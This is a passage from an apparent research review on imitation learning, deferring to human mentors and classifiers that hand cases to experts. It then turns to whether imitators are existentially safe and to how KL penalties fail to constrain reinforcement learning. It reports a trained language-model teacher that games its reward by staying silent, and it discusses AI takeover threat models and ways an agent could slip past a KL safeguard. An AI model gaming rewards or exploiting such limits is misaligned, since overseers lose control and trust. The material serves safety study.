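Consensus sampling takes the set of models as given, but an imitator has to build that set. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built one by training several adapters (small sets of extra weights) for the same language model on resampled versions of the same data, with different settings. The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any adapter assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any adapter assigns to any other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that this comparison doesn't rule out.

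On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to a single answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers corrupted the accompanying information, it still committed 65–71% of the time, down from 87–92%. The rule clearly responds to bad evidence, but even without corruption, up to about one in ten committed answers were wrong, and checking whether the adapters agreed did not reveal those errors.

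This rule also differs from the conservative imitator's. With models A and B, the lowest probability for the handle is 60% and the highest for the rim is 40%, so the system would always choose the handle. Always making the same choice is sensible for a factual question with one right answer, but it does not preserve a demonstrator's probabilities.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a language model's error shows up as disagreement between models. It compares models that differ only in their random starting point, as well as less closely related ones. Adding more models does not reveal errors that they all share, for instance because none is large enough to represent the right answer (the realizability problem).

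As models grew, the shared error shrank faster than the disagreement. In one family, a tenfold increase in size cut the shared error by about 42% and the disagreement by about 31%, so disagreement made up a larger fraction of the remaining error. This is encouraging for query rules, though the models were predicting text rather than human actions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less when they share more of their training before being trained separately. Adapters for a single language model share nearly all of it, so they take little compute but are a poor source of disagreement.

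Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think that ensembles may be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse ensembles unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant kind of model. In the travel agent experiment, the model that held the imitator back had about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight. An ensemble of five networks trained on the same data would be unlikely to include a model like it.

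## What if the person asked for help is unreliable?

Deferring to a person reduces the danger only if that person decides well. The conservative imitator is guaranteed only to stay close to its demonstrator, so the guarantee holds whatever the demonstrator's faults. A system meant to outperform its mentor, the person it asks for help, requires stronger assumptions about the mentor's mistakes.

### A mentor whose most likely action is the best one

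Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied an agent that can let a mentor choose the action at any step. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor knows the reward and how the world works, and the agent knows neither. The agent gets a single attempt in a world that may contain traps. Kosoy proved that the agent can earn nearly all the available reward in the long run if the mentor is reliable in a particular way.

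She gives an example with three actions. One leads into a trap where the agent never earns anything again, one wastes a step, and one earns a point. If the mentor is Boltzmann-rational and values are scaled so that the whole future is worth at most 1, the theorem requires the rationality parameter β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is roughly the number of steps the agent plans for.

If t is a million and β is t^(2/3), or 10,000, the mentor takes the best action e^10,000 times as often as they enter the trap, because the trap forfeits all future reward. Wasting a step loses only a millionth of that reward, so the mentor does it 99% as often as they take the best action. Alone, the mentor would earn about half of the available reward. The agent earns nearly all of it by watching the mentor for a small share of the steps and then repeating the mentor's most common action.

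This is the same majority vote that let the chess models play better than the players they learned from, so an operator who usually stops short of the cup would teach the agent to stop short every time. Kosoy also covers mentors who act on beliefs rather than knowledge, but only if the agent can treat those beliefs as well calibrated, which rules out an operator who always misjudges the distance.

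A reader of the post objected that a Boltzmann-rational mentor always has some chance of entering the trap. Kosoy replied that this chance has to shrink as the planning horizon grows, so the mentor must be more careful when there is more to lose. A person with a fixed chance of disaster at each step fails this condition once the horizon is long enough.

### A mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, let the agent observe the reward directly, so she could assume much less about the mentor's ordinary decisions. The mentor must avoid every catastrophic action and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal one. An action is catastrophic if it loses a share of future reward that doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

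Suppose an operator stops short of the cup 95% of the time and grasps it firmly 5% of the time, but never breaks anything. The agent can learn from the operator that both movements are safe and from the reward that the firm grasp is better, so it doesn't have to copy the operator's usual habit. However, if the operator always stops short, the firm grasp has a probability of zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

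Kosoy acknowledged that the assumption is unrealistic for humans. Because the theory assumes that the mentor can already avoid every catastrophe, it is also unsuitable for studying how AI might prevent them. MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an announcement of a later version, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor couldn't handle alone. The main analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

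#### A trap with a probability of one in a billion

In an online discussion, Cohen asked Kosoy whether her result limits the agent's chance of entering a trap that the mentor enters with probability 10⁻⁹. She agreed that it doesn't, because the result assumes that the mentor's probability of an unsafe action is exactly zero. The agent relies on this assumption to treat anything the mentor might do as safe, so even a very rare exception breaks the reasoning.

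Kosoy added that the result is straightforward to extend to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with probability δ, provided δ is much smaller than ε, the minimum probability of an optimal action. If ε is 1%, a δ of 10⁻⁹ looks small enough, but 0.5% looks too large. Getting the best guarantee requires knowing both values.

Cohen instead wanted a limit on how much more likely a disaster becomes when the agent acts in the mentor's place, one that holds without anyone knowing how likely each trap was to begin with. His imitator needs only a guess at the prior weight of the true model. Kosoy attributed the difference to their aims. Cohen wants the agent to imitate the mentor well, whereas she wants it to perform nearly optimally after learning from a mentor who doesn't, which requires stronger assumptions.

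She also gave rough figures for the earlier theory, in which the agent doesn't see the reward. If the mentor takes an unsafe action with probability at most e^−β at each step, the probability that the agent takes one over a horizon of t steps is at most about t^(2/3)/β. With a million steps and β = 100,000, the agent's limit is 10%, which is a fairly weak guarantee given an unrealistically careful mentor whose own limit is e^−100,000 per step.

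### Being about as safe as the mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, accept a mentor who may be unsafe and try to make the agent nearly as safe. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Let μ be the chance of getting through a step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all of them is the product

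μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's product of probabilities minus the agent's. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

To use an answer again, the agent has to assume that it also works in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If x and x′ are two situations and m(x) is the mentor's action in x, they assume

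|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

for some constant L. Suppose L is 0.001 per centimetre and the mentor has shown how to grasp a cup 30 centimetres away. Using the same movement at 32 centimetres then adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

#### When asking occasionally isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues proved that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

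The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, which the agent can't infer from the safe actions in other sections. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, with situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent asks for help 1,000 times, it learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action adds a risk of 0.000025 on average, and the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

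The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It uses these weights to propose an action, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each mistake. As T grows, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

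#### Good performance after irreversible choices

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn a high reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

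Some earlier definitions of regret compare the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent reaches. An agent in Hell then looks perfect because no action there could help. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare the total reward each earns on its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses a point at every step after the first.

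They proved that the agent's average loss per step can approach zero while it asks for help less and less often. Unlike Kosoy's theory, theirs allows infinitely many states and doesn't require the mentor to avoid traps. But it guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor's reward, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward.

The agent may need a lot of help. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on queries grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With n = 2 and a million steps, the limit is 100,000 queries, ignoring constants. With n = 10, it is about 534,000, and it wouldn't fall to 10% of the steps until T reached about 10²². The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

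#### What matching the mentor is worth

Suppose a mentor has a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step. The chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. An agent that matched the mentor exactly would have no regret but would almost certainly cause a disaster. An agent that crashed on the first step would have a regret of only about 0.005 percentage points, so regret barely distinguishes a careful agent from a reckless one in this case. To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, the mentor would need a risk of about one in a million per step.

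Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. The bounds are more informative over shorter periods, when the mentor still has a good chance of avoiding disaster.

The table applies the three sets of assumptions to four operators. The first three never cause a disaster.

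| Operator | Kosoy, reward hidden | Kosoy, reward visible | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually grasps firmly, sometimes stops short | Agent learns the firm grasp | Agent learns the firm grasp | Not covered |
| Usually stops short, sometimes grasps firmly | No guarantee | Agent learns the firm grasp | Not covered |
| Always stops short | No guarantee | No guarantee | Agent does about as well as the operator |
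| Has a fixed chance of disaster at each step | No guarantee over long periods | No guarantee from the stated result | Agent is about as safe as the operator |

Plaut and colleagues' model assumes that the mentor always takes the same action in a given situation, so it does not cover the first two operators or an operator who gets tired.

### Corrections from people who are not in control

A mentor who acts sensibly alone may do worse when taking over from a machine. Kosoy discussed a similar objection online. If an AI is partway through building a nuclear reactor that the mentor doesn't understand, the mentor may not know what is safe to do next. She suggested that the mentor keep a diary of their reasoning and that the AI maintain it too, so that whoever takes over can follow the plan.

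The problem also arises on much shorter timescales. In DAgger, a person may have to give steering commands while the learner is driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people rely on feeling how a machine responds. If the system carries out only some of their commands, the steering seems to lag, and people may overcorrect or change how they drive. The learner then trains on actions the person would not have taken with full control.

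In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps control until the car has recovered, and the system records actions only during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a two-lane road with parked cars to avoid. Each method started with a policy trained on 10,000 human actions, then trained it for five more rounds.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose policies became unstable in the later rounds. By then the person controlled only about 44% of steps, down from 85%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the person's actions worse, but they didn't measure the actions' quality directly.

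The researchers also tested the policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They warn that there was too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for when not to trust the policy. It trains several networks, records how much their outputs differ whenever the person takes over, and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as in states below it.

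Both the corrections and the threshold depend on the person noticing danger in time. If someone often takes over late, when the networks already disagree strongly, the threshold will probably be too high and the system will classify some dangerous states as safe. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable wherever people can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

### Supervisors who do things differently

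Two competent people may correct a robot in different ways, and a system can wrongly treat the difference as its own uncertainty. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) studied fleets of robots that share a small group of human supervisors. In one experiment, two people helped four robot arms push blocks around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

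Checking whether several networks choose the same action can mislead here, because one might choose clockwise and another anticlockwise even though both have learned that either route works. IIFL instead uses the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, to compare the probabilities that two policies give to every action. If both policies give each route a 50% chance, the divergence is zero and the robot doesn't need to ask. If one gives clockwise 90% and the other 10%, the divergence is about 3.5.

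With IIFL, the four arms reached the target an average of 36.3 times per trial, compared with 20.3 for a similar policy that didn't learn from supervisors during the trial and 7.0 for an earlier interactive method that predicts a single action. But blocks still hit the obstacle or a wall about 37 times per trial, roughly as often as without the interactive learning.

In a simulated cube-stacking task, IIFL completed 26.7 tasks on average. When the researchers sent supervisors to robots at random instead of to those with the highest uncertainty, the fleet completed none. The better uncertainty estimate takes about 340 times as long to compute as the usual one.

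Datta and colleagues assume that every supervisor is optimal or nearly so. IIFL can accept several good answers but has no way to identify a bad one, and they leave the problem of poor supervisors to future work.

### Choosing whom to ask

When people's skills differ, a system can try to send each question to the person best able to answer it. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) studies agents that learn a reward from teachers who compare two clips of behaviour. Each teacher is modelled as Boltzmann-rational, with a rationality parameter β that depends on the question, so the same teacher can be reliable on one comparison and close to guessing on another.

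Four simulated teachers had different specialities. On a walking task, the agent scored 890 when it always asked the most expert teacher and 259 when it asked one at random. On balancing a pole on a cart, it scored 756 and 396, though these two scores varied a lot from run to run.

Some questions compared clips from two different specialities, so no teacher was well suited to answer them. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoided this and raised the walking score to 950. On the pole task it lowered the score to 580, possibly because comparisons between similar clips provided too little information. Favouring similar clips about which the learned reward models also disagreed gave a score of 794.

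These gains show the benefit of perfect knowledge of the teachers, because the system had each teacher's β for every question. With real people it would have to estimate their skill, as ILEED does for demonstrators. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts at estimating skill suggested it would be hard.

### When should a classifier hand over a case?

Researchers have worked out the decision to ask most fully for classification, where a model sorts cases such as X-rays into categories. In learning to defer, the model either gives an answer or passes the case to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the fewest errors result from deferring whenever

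highest probability the classifier gives any category ≤ probability that the expert is right

where both are the true probabilities for that particular case. Suppose the classifier is 70% sure of its answer and the expert is right about 85% of such cases. Deferring cuts the chance of error from 30% to 15%. If the classifier is 95% sure, it should answer. When asking has a cost, the system adds that cost to the expert's error. If a consultation is as costly as a 20% chance of error, the expert's total in the first case is 35%, and the classifier should answer after all.

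The expert doesn't need to be better overall to help. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of 800 easy cases and 60% of 200 hard ones, while the expert is right on 90% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones. Alone, the classifier gets 880 right and the expert gets 890. If the classifier keeps the easy cases and defers the hard ones to the expert, together they get 930 right.

The rule is relative, like Plaut and colleagues' guarantee. If the classifier is 50% sure and the expert is right 60% of the time, the system should defer, but its answer will still be wrong in 40% of such cases.

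#### Training the two parts together

Mozannar and Sontag show why a system can waste the expert's skill if it estimates the classifier's confidence and the expert's accuracy separately and then compares them. A simple classifier trained on every case may do badly on all of them, when it could have concentrated on the cases the expert finds hard.

Their method adds one more output to the classifier, for deferring. Training rewards the output for the correct category on every example, and the deferral output on examples that the expert got right. If p is the probability of the most likely category and q is the probability that the expert is right, the two outputs settle at

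p/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q)

With p = 0.70 and q = 0.85, the two outputs are 0.38 and 0.46, so the system defers. Choosing the larger output always gives the same decision as the rule above. Training requires examples that have both the expert's answer and the correct one. If the supposedly correct answers share the expert's mistakes, the system will overestimate how reliable the expert is.

#### Experts who get tired

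Most work on deferral assumes that an expert's accuracy stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling data set whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all had passed the attention checks.

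When an expert's accuracy changes over time, the best rule for deferring uses their current accuracy. If an expert's accuracy on some kind of case falls from 83% early in the morning to 72% later, a classifier that is 77% sure should defer early in the morning and answer for itself later. Mou and colleagues estimate the change with a recurrent network that uses whether the expert's recent answers were right. Their method consistently beat standard deferral on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but they simulated the experts, in one case from the accuracy curves of real annotators.

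Once deployed, the system can check an expert only on the cases it defers to them. When it doesn't defer, it keeps relying on the last result it observed. If a radiologist has a bad hour and the system stops sending cases, it may not find out that the radiologist has improved after a lunch break. Sending an occasional test case would reveal the improvement, but would make some answers worse.

#### Several experts, or a shared decision

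Adding experts can make the classifier itself worse. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the need to learn which expert to trust, a problem that doesn't arise with only one expert. Their method picks one reliable expert for each training example, which makes the task much like deferring to a single person.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses real people's image labels, with added errors, to test a system that learns whom to ask as it goes along. The system was more accurate than a simple rule that asked a random expert whenever the classifier was less than 50% confident. The experts it chose were also more accurate than those chosen at random.

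Handing over a case completely can be a mistake even when the system picks the right expert. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers cases where the machine and the person each have part of the information. Suppose two yes-or-no properties divide machine parts into four equally common categories. A camera shows the classifier one property, and a worker can feel the other. Working alone, each can only narrow the choice to two categories and is right half the time, so handing the case to the worker gains nothing. If the system asked the worker only about the property they can feel and combined the answer with what the camera shows, it would be right every time.

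## Does imitating fallible humans make an advanced system safe?

A robot that copied its operator perfectly would break cups as often as the operator does. Copying people's limits may still be reassuring when the concern is human extinction, because no person has ever caused it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

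### The argument from what people are like

Cohen and Hutter expect that an advanced imitator would not take control of humanity and then let everyone die, because its behavior should be hard to tell apart from a person's. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person.

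The argument doesn't require people to be wise or kind. It allows for an imitator that lies, steals or starts a fight, since people do all of these. It also relies partly on human incompetence. For example, someone writing a story about a machine that conquers the world doesn't know how to conquer the world, so Cohen and Hutter point out that an imitator of this writer would produce the sort of plan that works only in a story.

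### Would an imitator copy human limits?

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) questions whether imitating humans makes an advanced system safe. To predict human decisions well, a flexible system presumably has to learn something like the planning behind them, and it won't learn that planning exactly. A person may plan only so far ahead, or may stop caring about extra gains beyond some point. If the system learned the planning without these limits, it could pursue a goal much further than any person would and do great damage.

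Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would be evidence against such a planner. Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, and even an author who spends hours on a paper's wording behaves nothing like that. In some situations, a person's choice might match the unlimited planner's. But the imitator's explanation has to fit the whole data set, and "acts like a person, except in these few situations" is more complex than "acts like a person".

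Krueger had encountered a similar reply in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post about using imitators to prevent dangerous AI. He called it "a very good argument" but wasn't sure it was decisive, because neural networks may learn in stages. A network might learn to plan before it learns the human restrictions on planning, and be dangerous in between. He also allowed that an imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless.

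### Nobody has seen how people use that much power

When Grilo (2024) shared *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but called the argument weak. He argued that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with such power, and an imitator that had it would be extrapolating. He thought that at least 10% of people would probably take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and spend it.

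Grilo replied that few people want to go that far. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take risks for $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. It would also gain power gradually, as people usually do. There would be many imitators, and because inventions have tended to spread through the economy, one imitator would be unlikely to suddenly control all the others and everyone else. Grilo accepted that a random person who suddenly gained total control might well become a tyrant.

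Barnett agreed that sudden, near-unlimited power is unlikely, but said this was a different argument, in which the system is safe because it is weak, whatever its motives. He thought it unwise to rely on weakness in the long run. Both men expected that most people would reject extinction even with total power. The second premise is therefore more convincing than the first, although nobody can test it.

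Some plans would deliberately give imitators unusual power. *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether many imitators, running much faster than people, could police the world and stop anyone from building dangerous AI. A commenter objected that people are reasonably benign only while they have little power over others. The post's author replied that imitators of well-adjusted people wouldn't kill everyone, however strange their situation became, and that operators could keep control by offering incentives. The evidence for both replies comes from people with far less power than the plan would give the imitators.

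"Very few" also means that some people would accept extinction. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on the forum, pointed to extremists who want most or all of humanity dead. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He added that many people who call for a smaller population would never kill anyone to achieve it.

But an imitator could reproduce a dangerous person without anyone intending it. Given data from many groups of people, the design in *Just Imitate Humans?* would pick one group at random and act like its members for a while. If one group in 100,000 would misuse great power, about ten in a million such runs would imitate a group that would.

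### One error in a million decisions

Suppose a person makes one serious error per million decisions. At 100 decisions a day, that is one error every 27 years, which most employers would accept. If a million copies of an imitator with the same error rate each make 1,000 decisions, they make a billion decisions in total and, on average, 1,000 serious errors.

The harm depends partly on whether the errors coincide. The decisions can be divided into 1,000 rounds, in each of which every copy makes one decision. If the copies err independently, there is about one error per round on average, and the chance of ten or more in a given round is about one in nine million. People can probably deal with errors that arrive one or two at a time.

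If a million copies fully share their errors, they all fail in the same rare situation, such as when a convincing false report reaches them all. If this situation arises in one round in a million, the average over 1,000 rounds, or a billion decisions, is still 1,000 errors. But a trial of that length has a 99.9% chance of showing no errors and a 0.1% chance of all the copies failing together.

Shared errors also defeat cross-checking. Suppose three copies must approve each of the billion decisions. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are ever wrong about the same decision is about one in a billion. If they make identical errors, we should still expect 1,000 errors to get through.

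The cause of an error determines whether copies share it. Copies that preserve a demonstrator's probability of taking each action make random slips at different times, much as separate people would, but they all share the same false beliefs and consistent biases. Imitating many different people would dilute each person's quirks, but it wouldn't remove the mistakes that most people make or the flaws in the imitation.

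Measurements of language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. Using models from different companies helps less than hoped. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, possibly because the companies use overlapping training data and similar methods.

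Better models may make the problem worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. These models weren't imitating particular people, so the finding may not apply to models that are.

Grilo's point about many imitators is still persuasive. A single slip wouldn't be enough for a takeover, which would need a long series of deliberate actions, and if one imitator went wrong, the others could resist it. They would help much less if they all had the same fault. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes an everyday version of this problem, in which someone rejected by one bank gains little by applying to another because both banks' models make the same errors.

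A gradual increase in power would also give people time to notice a shared fault and correct it in every copy. This would not help with a fault that appears only when the copies have great power.

### When imitation is only the first stage

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think such agents could cause human extinction and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators.

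Advanced language models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. A base model first learns to predict text, much of it written by people. Reinforcement learning then trains it to earn reward, which can take it beyond human ability, much as the students in weak-to-strong generalisation outperformed their supervisors. Developers commonly limit how much this second stage changes the model by penalising it for moving too far from the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2025) shows how this safeguard can fail.

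#### How the penalty works

The penalty uses the KL divergence, the measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that appeared earlier. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty (it isn't the rationality parameter of earlier sections). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to

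π₀(a) × exp(reward of a / β)

Suppose the base model takes a normal action 99.9% of the time and a strange one 0.1% of the time. The normal action earns a reward of 0.5 and the strange one earns 1. With β = 0.1, the trained policy takes the strange action 13% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 96% of the time. If the base model had given the strange action a probability of zero, the trained policy would never take it, whatever the reward.

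Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 5 percentage points would let a system move 5 points of probability onto the action with the highest reward, even if the demonstrator never took that action and the imitation was perfect.

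#### What the imitator can't rule out

Developers can also set a fixed KL budget. Always taking an action that the base model takes with probability p uses ln(1/p) nats of that budget.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives it a probability of 0.5%. Imitation training minimizes KL(person ‖ imitator), which here is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But a policy that always takes the harmful action has a KL divergence of only 5.3 nats from the imitator, so a limit of 6 nats allows it, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

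More data would lower the 0.5%, but new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts the person well has a variant that makes the same predictions until a particular new event occurs, then starts maximising reward. Data from before the event can't be used to tell the two programs apart.

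If the added instruction takes 20 bits, each altered program has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. Together, the altered programs make the imitator give reward-maximising behaviour at least about a one-in-a-million chance after the event, even if the person would never behave that way. An agent can therefore imitate the person until the event and then switch to maximising reward, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues.

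Extra training data rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened rises extremely slowly, so the safe budget hardly grows. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

The theorem describes an imitator that no computer could run exactly. Its result is worrying only if earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues think such harm is likely when the reward is imperfect and the agent is capable enough to interfere with how people control it.

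#### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art language model. They had one copy play a student in a written conversation and used reinforcement learning to train a policy to play the teacher. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. The teacher's KL budget relative to the base model, Mixtral, was 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

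With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the fixed length of the transcript. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time.

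A policy within 10 nats of the base model can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The policy was therefore probably further from real people than from the base model, which imitates them.

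When the researchers doubled the transcript's length without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat budget. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the untrained base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

A silent teacher is a mild failure, and the experiment covered only one small task. The researchers dropped one of their seven training runs because its teacher learned to earn much less reward than the others. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns low probability. It doesn't show that maximising reward is generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

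#### A more cautious base model

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with the conservative imitator described earlier. As long as the imitator's set of models includes the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. In the earlier example, the true model gives the harmful action a probability of zero, so no policy within a finite budget can take that action.

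There is still no practical version of this imitator. When its models disagree, there may be no policy within the budget, and the system then has to ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues also expect the penalty to limit how far a system can surpass people.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Cohen and colleagues thought this could exclude too much, because people might happily reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would not take themselves. Another reader doubted that rewards extend to new situations any better than normal behaviour does.

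A demonstrator who is only mostly safe weakens this protection. Suppose the demonstrator makes a catastrophic error once in a million decisions, and the error happens to earn more reward than the right action. Even if the base model copies the demonstrator perfectly, an agent with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the base model on that decision could raise the chance of the error to about 9.5%. At 10 nats, the chance could reach about 76%.
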